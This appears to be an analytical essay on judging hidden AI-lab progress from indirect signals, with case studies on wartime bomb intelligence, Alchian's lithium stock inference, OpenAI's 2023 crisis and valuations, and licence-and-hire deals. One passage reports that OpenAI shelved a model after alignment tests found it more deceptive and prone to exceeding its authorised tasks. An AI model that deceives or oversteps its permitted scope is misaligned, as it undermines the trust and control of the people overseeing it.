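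Flerov was also mostly wrong about Germany, which had a uranium project but, as Holloway explains, essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb. Nuclear papers can also disappear in wartime because physicists move to other work, as Kurchatov did when he left nuclear physics to protect ships from magnetic mines. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 might have inferred a Soviet bomb project that didn't exist yet.

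The bookseller Ptak quotes a claim that the lack of American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's 1940 discovery also helped convince the Soviets, but adds that the Nazi-Soviet pact gave Americans another reason not to respond.

Szilard had once read too much into secrecy. In January 1939 he learned of a telegram to a colleague that called Joliot's experiments secret, and he assumed they were about fission. Joliot's team did soon work on fission, but Weart points out that the colleague had left Paris before those experiments began, and it isn't clear what the telegram meant. Szilard attributed the secrecy to scientists' usual wish to stay ahead of rivals. AI labs have the same motive, so one lab's silence is much weaker evidence than silence across a whole field.

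### What Soviet intelligence already knew

Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the Soviet secret police, noticed the same gap in the journals, so he asked Soviet officers in America, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the uranium research was going on.

Spies soon supplied much better evidence than the journals. Shamberg reports that in September 1941 the London station passed on an account of a meeting at which a British committee concluded that a bomb could be ready in two years. The following month, according to Holloway's interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Moscow received a British report explaining how to make a bomb with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. On 10 March 1942 the secret police prepared a letter telling Stalin that the British military considered the problem solved in principle.

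If Flerov wrote in April, Soviet spies had already reported the same thing to the leadership months earlier, in far more detail. Shamberg concludes that Flerov's letter was not decisive. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit the intelligence reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest.

But the Soviet leadership was slow to act even on a stolen technical report. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick to make Moscow waste scarce resources. The Independent recounts that he told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." The German army's advance was also a more urgent problem. Stalin did not sign an order to investigate a uranium bomb until 28 September 1942, after separate information about German work had arrived.

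Flerov's observation could have helped settle Beria's doubts. A hostile government can feed false documents to a spy, but making physicists in several countries stop publishing would be much harder. The missing papers were therefore separate evidence that the spies' story was true, though nothing suggests that Beria used them that way.

### Alchian and the bomb metal

Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. America's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, used liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen that must be kept hundreds of degrees below zero, which makes it awkward to carry in an aircraft. RAND's economists knew a new bomb was coming and asked which metal it needed, but their colleagues in physics and engineering refused to tell them.

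Alchian reasoned that the company supplying the metal could expect much larger sales, and that its share price would rise as investors anticipated them. The candidates he later recalled included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up the producers in a government yearbook, which took about ten minutes, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen sharply, while the others had barely moved. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND made him withdraw it.

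The memo was right about lithium. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, the United States set off its first bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride, a solid at room temperature. The 15-megaton blast remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

RAND destroyed the memo, so Newhard (2014) tried to reconstruct the study in *The stock market speaks*. He took daily closing bids, the prices buyers were offering, from the *Wall Street Journal* for 1953 and 1954. He compared four producers with one another and the Dow Jones index. He left out companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse because they were too large for one metal to affect their share price. The percentages below are calculated from his prices.

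| Company | Metal | 31 Dec 1953 to 26 Feb 1954 (before the test) | 26 Feb to 30 Dec 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. of America | Lithium | +73% | +224% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | +10% | +49% |
| American Smelting & Refining | Thallium | +2% | +57% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +84% |
| Dow Jones index | – | +5% | +36% |

Lithium Corp. stands out both before and after the test, but its share prices don't match Alchian's memory. In one account, he recalled that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote the memo in January, before the test. In Newhard's data, the shares ended December at $5.125 and first reached $13 on 23 March, three weeks after the test. Either Alchian wrote the memo later than he remembered, or he wrote it after seeing a much smaller rise.

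The press had also linked lithium to the hydrogen bomb. *Popular Science* suggested in 1952 that lithium would play a key part in the weapon. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named Lithium Corp. as one of three producers. Investors could then have bought the shares because of the article, and Alchian could have found his answer in it. The shares rose 49% that January, but Newhard's monthly figure doesn't show how much of the rise came before the article.

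In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested Alchian's earlier dates with prices collected by hand from newspapers. Struby used January to July 1953 to estimate the stock's normal weekly return, subtracted that from the actual return in each later week, and added up the differences. By this measure, Lithium Corp.'s gains became statistically significant in mid-November and mostly stayed so until mid-December, though they amounted to only a little over 20%.

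That result is fragile. If the normal period ends in June instead of July, the gains are no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Allowing for movements in the Dow leaves one significant week, although the daily figures are less affected. If most of 1954 also counts as normal, the gains are generally not significant until the end of March 1954, after the nuclear test. Struby points out that those later months may not have been normal, because investors could still have been reacting to news about the bomb.

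The autumn rise also has a more ordinary explanation. On 30 November 1953 Lithium Corp. reported a profit of $113,071 for the first nine months of the year, up from $16,446 a year earlier. People who knew the figures in advance may have bought shares. Most lithium went into greases and ceramics, and demand for both was growing. Some of the profit may have come from government orders, so the two explanations could overlap. Newhard could have checked whether shares of Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, rose at the same time. A rise at both companies would have suggested that the cause was lithium rather than something particular to one firm.

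A reconstruction like Newhard's can show that the evidence was available, but not what Alchian wrote or when. Anyone who compared these four companies in early 1954 would have picked lithium, but Newhard and Struby both knew the answer before they chose their companies and dates.

Even if share prices had nothing to do with the bomb, Alchian would have had a one in four chance of picking lithium, because one of the four stocks had to rise the most. His correct choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 4 as evidence that the method works, though the size of the rise adds some further evidence. People retell the story because he was right. If another economist had used the same method on a different secret and got it wrong, there would probably be no paper about it.

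### Share prices and private rounds

Even if Alchian's method worked, it depended on conditions that a private funding round mostly lacks. He only needed to know which of a few metals the bomb used, and a small difference between their producers' share prices could help him choose. People who study an AI lab's funding usually have no such short list of answers to compare, because they want to know whether the lab has made "progress", which could mean a new training method, a better model or a promising early experiment.

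Making the bomb also required buying lithium. Lithium Corp. was small and specialised enough for the extra demand to matter, and its sales rose from $2.3 million in 1953 to $12.2 million in 1956. An AI lab has to buy computing power, but it uses it for failed experiments as well as successful ones, and its competitors buy much the same chips. The main chip makers are also more like DuPont than Lithium Corp., because one lab's discovery would rarely change their sales much.

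Knowing what a laboratory is buying doesn't reveal whether its idea works, either. According to Newhard, the bomb's designers expected a yield of about five or six megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Nobody could have learned this from share prices in January, because the test hadn't happened yet. At best, Alchian discovered an ingredient. When Flerov discovered the effort to build a bomb, nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction. Neither inferred the kind of finished, unpublished result that people hope to detect from an AI lab's funding.

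Many people could trade Lithium Corp.'s shares, and the law at the time hardly restricted trading on inside information. A mining engineer, a chemical supplier and a well-read investor might each have known something different and bought a few shares without explaining why. Newhard thinks private knowledge spread gradually through the market this way, but he doesn't identify the buyers, so this explanation is a guess. In a private funding round, by contrast, an AI lab negotiates one price with a lead investor and chooses who else may buy. A supplier's engineer who has heard that the lab's latest model is disappointing has no easy way to bet against the lab.

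A daily price also lets outsiders compare each movement with the news. Two days after Castle Bravo, when the newspapers had reported only an "atomic device", Lithium Corp. was at $8.75, slightly below its price before the test. The *New York Times* reported on 14 March that the device was a hydrogen bomb, and the shares climbed from $10.75 on 15 March to $13.125 on 23 March. If a lab raises money once or twice a year, its new price reflects months of research, hiring, market enthusiasm and changes in the cost of computing, and outsiders can't tell which of these moved it.

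Alchian could also compare the other producers' share prices on the same dates, which helped him separate news about lithium from a general rise in the market. AI labs' funding rounds close months apart and often on different terms, so comparing their valuations is much less useful. A stock-market listing would give a lab a daily price and many more traders. But those traders would be valuing the whole company, including its sales, costs and chances of raising more money, so an unpublished result would account for only a small part of the price.

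## OpenAI, 2023–2024: a reported breakthrough, departures and a $157 billion valuation

OpenAI was not publicly traded in November 2023, so outsiders trying to work out what its researchers had found had to rely on who was leaving and what private buyers would pay for its shares. There was plenty of news about both over the next year. Some observers concluded that the company had discovered something frightening, and others that its research had stalled.

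### The firing of Sam Altman and the Q* report

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, then chief scientist and a board member, had pushed for the dismissal. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and the board took Altman back within days.

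The board's vague statement left people looking for a cause, and Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) soon offered one. Two people told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could solve certain maths problems given enough computing power. It only worked at the level of schoolchildren, but the researchers were very optimistic about where it would lead. This seemed to fit what Altman had told a summit in San Francisco the day before he lost his job, that OpenAI had pushed "the frontier of discovery forward" within the last couple of weeks.

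Reuters acknowledged that its reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Their sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* soon reported that the board never received such a letter. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) quoted a source who agreed and added that research progress played no part in the firing.

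The Reuters story claimed that OpenAI had a promising new method and that the method helped to get Altman fired. These claims could be true separately. Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, took the maths result seriously but not as a sign of doom. Much of the online discussion treated the two claims as one. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked "what did Ilya see?", and according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, the question became a common refrain among people who work on AI.

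### Employees with shares to sell

The employees' revolt may have reflected financial interest as well as confidence from people who knew the research, because many of them were about to sell shares in a tender offer, an organised sale of existing shares to outside buyers. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. By the day after the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price, according to an excerpt in The Loadstar's *THE INFORMATION reports*.

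An employee with shares worth $2 million at the planned price would have lost $1 million if the crisis had halved the company's value, and would have received no cash if the buyers had walked away. Signing a letter in support of Altman carried little risk by comparison, since Microsoft had offered to hire the staff and hundreds of colleagues were signing too. Employees had the same financial reason to sign whether the research was going well or badly, so the letter's likelihood ratio as evidence of a breakthrough is close to 1.

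Money was not the only reason people wanted Altman back. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had her own complaints about him but still wanted him to return. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, summarises her testimony that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process.

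Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale resumed after Altman's return, at the same $86 billion valuation. The buyers planned to take up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. They had settled on the price before Q* became public, so it could not have been the market's response to that news.

Sutskever acted against his financial interest. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that he owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to court documents that came out later. Someone who risks that much is probably sincere, so his vote was a credible signal that he thought Altman should go. It didn't show why, and people who had just read about Q* assumed that was the reason.

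Victor and Efrati, in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor resigned the night Sam Altman was fired. Press reports named Pachocki and Sidor as the researchers who had built Q*, using earlier work by Sutskever. If so, the people who knew the most about the project ended up on opposite sides, so knowing about it can't by itself explain which side someone took.

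### Six departures and two explanations

OpenAI lost many of its technical leaders over the following year. Six announced their departures between May and September 2024.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Announced in 2024 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | 14 May | To pursue a project that was personally meaningful to him |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of the superalignment team | 14 May | Safety had taken second place to "shiny products" |
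| John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment researcher | 5 August | To focus on alignment and hands-on technical work at Anthropic |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | 25 September | To make time for her "own exploration" |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | 25 September | To take a break |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research | 25 September | To explore new opportunities |

Sutskever went on to co-found Safe Superintelligence, and Murati and Zoph to start Thinking Machines Lab.

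People who thought OpenAI had found something alarming could point first to the departures of Sutskever and Leike in May. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to work out how humans could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company had promised the team 20% of its existing computing power. Other safety researchers had already left. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had resigned after losing confidence in the company, William Saunders had left earlier in the year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. On this view, the staff who thought hardest about dangerous AI knew what the next model would be like and decided they couldn't make it safe by staying.

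But safety researchers can also leave because their employer neglects them, regardless of what its latest models can do. Leike complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. Schulman, who like Leike joined Anthropic, said OpenAI had supported alignment research. Both discussed how the company treated their field, and neither said he had seen a frightening result.

Other observers drew the opposite conclusion. They thought the simplest explanation for the departures was that the leaders who left had seen the next results and found them disappointing. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and still had not released GPT-5 18 months later. If the company had been close to AI that could do most human work, they argued, its leaders would have had strong reasons to stay, both for their shares and for a place in history. Instead, two of them had joined a direct competitor.

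The alternatives were better than this argument implies. Investors were eager to back new labs with famous founders, and people who left could keep their vested shares. Sutskever could start his own lab and still profit if OpenAI succeeded. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, published in part as the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left.

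The stated reasons don't settle the matter, because people risk nothing by writing a polite farewell. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff also risked losing their vested shares under their exit agreements unless they promised not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his shares, which makes his stated loss of confidence much more credible than an ordinary goodbye post. In August 2024 two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman, citing repeated warnings from staff and board members that OpenAI had sacrificed safety for profit. All of this is evidence that some insiders distrusted the company, but it barely helps an outsider judge how far the research had got.

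If a breakthrough would scare away as many leaders as a stall would disappoint into leaving, the departures have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they aren't evidence for either. People who inferred a breakthrough and people who inferred a stall both needed a reason to think that one would cause more resignations than the other, and neither group had a good one.

### The round of October 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had code-named Strawberry. o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the good ones. The company reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, its flagship at the time.

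On the same day, The Information asked how investors could justify the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking. It estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) had risen by 150% since the end of 2023, to about $4 billion. Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their departures 13 days later. On 2 October, OpenAI said it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, including the new money.

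If the $150 billion did not include the new money, adding the $6.6 billion gives $156.6 billion, almost exactly the final valuation of $157 billion. In that case, the price hardly changed while three of the company's most senior technical people resigned. Investors may have thought the departures were unimportant, or they may have already agreed to the terms and not wanted to lose their place in a popular round. An outsider can't tell which from the final valuation alone.

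Anyone who knew only OpenAI's sales figures could have predicted a valuation much higher than $86 billion, so the increase to $157 billion does not require a secret breakthrough to explain it. The valuation rose by about 83% while revenue grew by 150%, so investors paid roughly 39 times annualised revenue, down from roughly 54 times. The comparison is rough because employees sold existing shares in the earlier deal, while the new investors could negotiate better rights. Investors could also try o1 themselves before they signed, so anything the round implied about reasoning models was already public.

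### What the lawsuit revealed about the firing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict in May 2026 and dismissed his claims. But the main participants in the 2023 crisis had to explain themselves under oath during the case.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that the decision had "no one single cause". In video evidence, she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati gave a similar account, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief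 says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Although he was chief scientist, Sutskever had relied on second-hand information about what was happening at the company. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and he admitted in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he had not checked several of her stories with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

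His testimony also makes it unlikely that a single discovery in 2023 prompted Altman's removal. He said he had considered it for at least a year, which takes the idea back to 2022. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of directors' departures made that possible, which explains the timing without reference to Q*.

Pachocki appears in the memo in a section about Altman allegedly telling him and Sutskever conflicting things about how the company would be run. A promising result may have raised the stakes in the two researchers' rivalry over who ran research, but that rivalry is different from fear of what the research had produced.

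OpenAI published a summary of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale in March 2024. After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers found that the board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. There was reason to treat the summary with caution, because a committee of OpenAI's new board had commissioned the inquiry and the company did not release the full findings. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, testified that the firm had not shared with the public what really happened. But the testimony of Toner and Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone and had little reason to protect him, is consistent with the summary.

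At most, the original theory holds in a weaker, indirect form. Piedmont Exedra reports that Tasha McCauley, another director, described growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Directors who expect powerful AI may be less willing to tolerate a chief executive they distrust. But they could expect it without a new result, because models had been improving for years.

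### What Pachocki saw in 2023

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gave the most direct account so far of OpenAI's research in the year of the crisis. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 a project called "RLSlow" produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague he calls Szymon, presumably Sidor, spent that night at the office, trying to take in the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

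Pachocki doesn't mention Q* or the firing. RLSlow may have been an earlier stage of the work on Q*, since the researchers, year and subject match. Altman's summit remark concerned something only a couple of weeks old, so it may have referred to a later advance. Pachocki was also recalling events from three years earlier, as an executive of a company about to raise money. His main claim is still easy to believe, because OpenAI released a reasoning model about 15 months after the night he describes, and its competitors soon built their own.

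OpenAI had therefore made real progress internally when the board fired Altman, and the people who guessed that its research had stalled in 2024 were wrong about the most important part of that research. Their mistake was partly understandable, because GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, but a lab can be slow to replace its flagship model while it advances quickly in another direction.

The progress may not have caused the firing or the departures. Pachocki found the result sobering, resigned in support of Altman and has since led the company's research. Sutskever, who had helped make the result possible, testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. No comparable testimony explains the other five departures. Leike's complaint about priorities comes closest to suggesting alarm at the progress, but it may have had as much to do with a shortage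 of computing power as with any particular result. Murati testified that the problems with Altman continued after his return, which could have been reason enough to leave, though she didn't give it as her reason at the time.

The board had other reasons for the firing, so anyone who correctly inferred a breakthrough from it was right by luck. The leak was the useful evidence in November 2023 because it was directly about the research. Anonymous sources described what a model could do, though their account was wrong or disputed on several points.

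### The $1.25 trillion price

OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors wired the company $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow. The valuation had risen by about 47% in six months.

The news about OpenAI's research and sales was less encouraging. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September.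 It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. OpenAI maintained that it was growing rapidly.

Only weeks after the shelving, some investors were willing to pay 25 times annualised revenue. They had probably seen more of the accounts than the public had, and they evidently didn't regard the shelving as a disaster for the business. But even if the round reaches $20 billion, the new investors will own just 1.6% of the company, and the headline valuation applies their price to all the other shares.

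Research is much harder to judge from the price, because several explanations could account for it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later in November, and investors may have seen encouraging results from it before they paid. They may equally have been thinking about ChatGPT's customers or OpenAI's planned 2027 stock-market listing. Deutscher notes that Anthropic was hoping for $1.5 trillion in its own listing, which would make $1.25 trillion look reasonable to someone comparing the two companies.

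The shelving is better evidence of an unpublished result. A company that gives up a planned release loses sales and invites awkward questions, so it has little reason to announce a failed alignment test if the model passed. It might prefer that explanation to admitting that the model was not very good, but reports of deception and unauthorised behaviour also reflect badly on the company. Those reports don't show how capable the model was, because a model can become better at its work and harder to control at the same time.

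## Inflection, Adept and Character.AI: large rounds followed by the loss of the founders

OpenAI's valuation kept rising after many of its technical leaders left. Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI were younger and depended much more on a few people. Each raised a large round in 2023 and lost its leaders to a far bigger company within a year and a half. None carried out its original plan, but investors in at least two of them reportedly got their money back or made a profit.

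| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 round | $1.3 billion (June) | $350 million (March) | $150 million (March) |
| Reported valuation | $4 billion | About $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Who hired the leaders | Microsoft (March 2024) | Amazon (June 2024) | Google (August 2024) |
| Staff who moved | Almost all | About two-thirds | About 30 researchers |
| Reported size of the deal | $650 million | Not disclosed | $2.7 billion |

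### What each lab had in 2023

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. They wanted to build a "personal AI" that people could talk to as a companion. Inflection released a chatbot called Pi, and the next month it announced a $1.3 billion round that brought its total funding to $1.525 billion (Inflection AI, 2023). Its first language model, Inflection-1, was reportedly about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT (The Decoder, *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI*, 2023).

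The lead investors were Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Nvidia. Their backing provided little new outside judgment of Inflection. Hoffman was backing his own company, and VentureBeat pointed out that Nvidia was the only new investor. Nvidia was also helping Inflection build a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips, so some of the money was likely to flow back to it. DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023) relays a Reuters report that part of the investment was cloud computing credit rather than cash.

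David Luan, a former vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, co-founded Adept in 2022. His co-founders included Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two Google researchers who later left Adept to start another company. Adept was training AI agents to use ordinary business software, for example to extract information from documents or send emails. By the time of its 2023 round, it had shown a prototype, ACT-1, that could carry out tasks in a web browser. According to GeekWire, the venture firms General Catalyst and Spark Capital led the round.

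Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots at Google. Shazeer also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. According to Contrary Research, both men left Google in late 2021 despite personal pleas from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their company trained its own models and let people chat with real or invented characters, which made it an early hit with consumers. In September 2023 it was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of more than $5 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2024). That round never happened, and the company's last official valuation was still $1 billion when Google hired the founders.

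All three labs therefore had working technology as well as famous founders. Outsiders who took the funding as a sign of working technology were right, but they couldn't tell from it whether the labs had anything their competitors would still lack a year later.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, called the deal "the most important non-acquisition in AI". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. The CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), is the most detailed public account of how such a deal works, although the published version leaves out the prices.

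Microsoft first paid for a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders agreed not to sue over the hiring, and it made its job offers conditional on that waiver. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others. Microsoft increased Inflection's credit line and lent back some of the engineers it had just hired to help during the handover.

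Inflection remained a separate company with a new chief executive, Sean White. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* announced the founders' departure and a plan to sell developers access to the company's models.

Adept and Character.AI followed a similar pattern. Amazon hired Luan and four other Adept co-founders and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models, agent technology and some datasets. Google hired Shazeer, De Freitas and their research team from Character.AI and also took a non-exclusive licence. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that Character.AI then stopped developing its own models and turned to free ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

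A company that hires a start-up's employees may pay the start-up's investors, even though the employees are free to resign. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the payment was needed to make Inflection's investors whole and to head off lawsuits claiming that the new recruits were stealing trade secrets. The investors' bargaining power thus comes from the threat of lawsuits. How much they get depends on that threat and on how badly the larger company wants the people, neither of which requires the start-up's models to be better than anyone else's.

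MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the Inflection deal at $650 million, less than half of what the company had raised. The gap could make sense if Microsoft, itself an investor, did not need to repay its own share, and if some of the original funding was computing credit. But the public figures don't show what each investor received.

Character.AI's investors made a profit. Google paid them $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last round, in a deal that valued the company at $2.5 billion. According to TechYes, Google did not technically acquire any shares. One investor, the venture firm Homebrew, thanked Shazeer in *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024) and mentioned that its partners also owned Google shares from their time working there.

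Critics suspected that Microsoft had chosen this structure to avoid a merger review. Microsoft denied this and told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA decided that the deal still counted as a merger, because a team and its shared know-how can be a business even without the company. It then cleared the deal, for reasons that reveal much about Inflection's position.

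### Getting paid when the plan fails

An investor who bought $10 million of Character.AI shares in March 2023 would have received about $25 million for them from Google seventeen months later, just as Character.AI was giving up on building its own models.

Two investors bidding for Character.AI shares in 2023 might have offered the same price for different reasons. One might have believed the company would build the best chatbot in the world, while the other expected it to fall behind but thought Google would eventually pay a large sum to get Shazeer back. The second investor would have been right. An outsider who saw only the price couldn't have told which investor had set it.

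The prospect of a payout from a licence-and-hire deal reduces the chance of success that an investor needs, as a liquidation preference does. But a liquidation preference is worth something only if the company has assets to hand over, while a licence-and-hire deal can raise cash from the founders' reputations, which the company doesn't own. That makes the prospect of a deal most valuable to investors in labs with famous founders. Those labs' funding rounds also attract the most speculation about secret breakthroughs.

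This does not explain the 2023 rounds, though. Large companies had long bought start-ups for their staff, but investors in early 2023 had not yet seen AI deals like these and could hardly have counted on one. The deals have probably affected later rounds more. By August 2024 investors had watched three of them in less than five months, and anyone backing a well-known researcher after that could reasonably expect some protection if the research failed. A large round raised since then is therefore weaker evidence of a result.

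The protection is also limited. For a venture fund, only getting its money back from Inflection would have been a disappointment. Character.AI's payout was half the valuation that investors had discussed the year before. Amazon disclosed no terms for its Adept deal, so it isn't clear how Adept's investors did. A potential buyer can lose interest. Microsoft, which had already invested in Adept and was reportedly among the companies discussing a deal, told Fortune that it did not want to acquire Adept.

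### Inflection-2.5

Twelve days before the Microsoft announcement, Inflection seemed to be doing very well. On 7 March 2024, *Inflection-2.5* (2024) introduced a model that the company said reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. The company also reported six million monthly users and an average Pi conversation of 33 minutes.

A model can score about 94% as high as GPT-4 and still make many more mistakes. VentureBeat reports that Inflection-2.5 scored 86.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and GPT-4 scored 92%, which is a ratio of about 94%. Inflection-2.5 got 13.7% of the problems wrong and GPT-4 got 8% wrong, so Inflection-2.5 made about 70% more mistakes.

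Some of the comparisons also favored Inflection. The Decoder noted that Inflection used a more complex prompting method on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than the one behind GPT-4's score. For one coding test, Inflection used GPT-4's score from May 2023. Inflection disclosed these choices, and they don't change the conclusion that it had built a strong model, which required real technical ability.

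The model's results also suggest that the money raised in 2023 helped Inflection build better models. Inflection-1 had used about 4% of GPT-4's training computation and reached about 72% of its average performance. With roughly ten times as much computation as Inflection-1, the newer model reached about 94%, though better methods may explain some of the improvement. Someone who predicted in June 2023 that Inflection would soon have a much better model would have been correct.

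But the level Inflection had reached was no longer rare. OpenAI had released GPT-4 almost a year earlier, and other labs had been spending too. The day after Inflection's announcement, Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four new models from four different companies in the previous four weeks, all scoring near or above GPT-4.

It was a mistake to read Inflection's funding as a sign of a lasting lead, because several labs had plenty of money to buy the computing power that improves a model. A lab can make rapid progress while its position relative to competitors stays the same or gets worse.

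Outsiders also didn't know that the company's future was already in doubt. The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March, six days before the launch, in connection with commitments by Microsoft and Inflection to keep the team together. Such letters often aren't binding, so the deal could still have collapsed. The benchmark results were still real, but anyone who used the announcement to judge Inflection's prospects as an independent lab was missing the most important fact about them.

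The founders' decision to leave is better evidence about those prospects than the benchmark scores, because the founders knew what the company was developing and what it would cost to continue. They may still have been proud of the research and left because they thought Microsoft could pay for more of it.

### What the regulator saw

Unlike most outsiders, the CMA could demand internal documents from both companies. It also questioned competitors, potential customers and some of Inflection's investors. It found that Pi's general intelligence and accuracy were broadly comparable to those of many competing chatbots, so Inflection's benchmark claims held up fairly well. Microsoft said that Inflection's models also cost less to train and run than some leading competitors' models.

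Its market position was much weaker. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth out of 14 chatbots by visits from the UK, with less than 5% of the total, compared with between 60% and 70% for ChatGPT. Many competitors grew substantially between January and April, while Pi's share barely moved, even though Inflection had said that the new model was speeding up its growth. These figures exclude people who used Pi through its app, so Pi may have been somewhat more popular than they suggest, but app users are unlikely to have made it a leader.

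Inflection thought Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart. The CMA found no objective way to measure that quality, and several competitors said other chatbots had it too. Many of the features Inflection was developing would have been easy to copy if customers had wanted them. One potential customer considered testing Inflection's models but thought rivals were improving faster.

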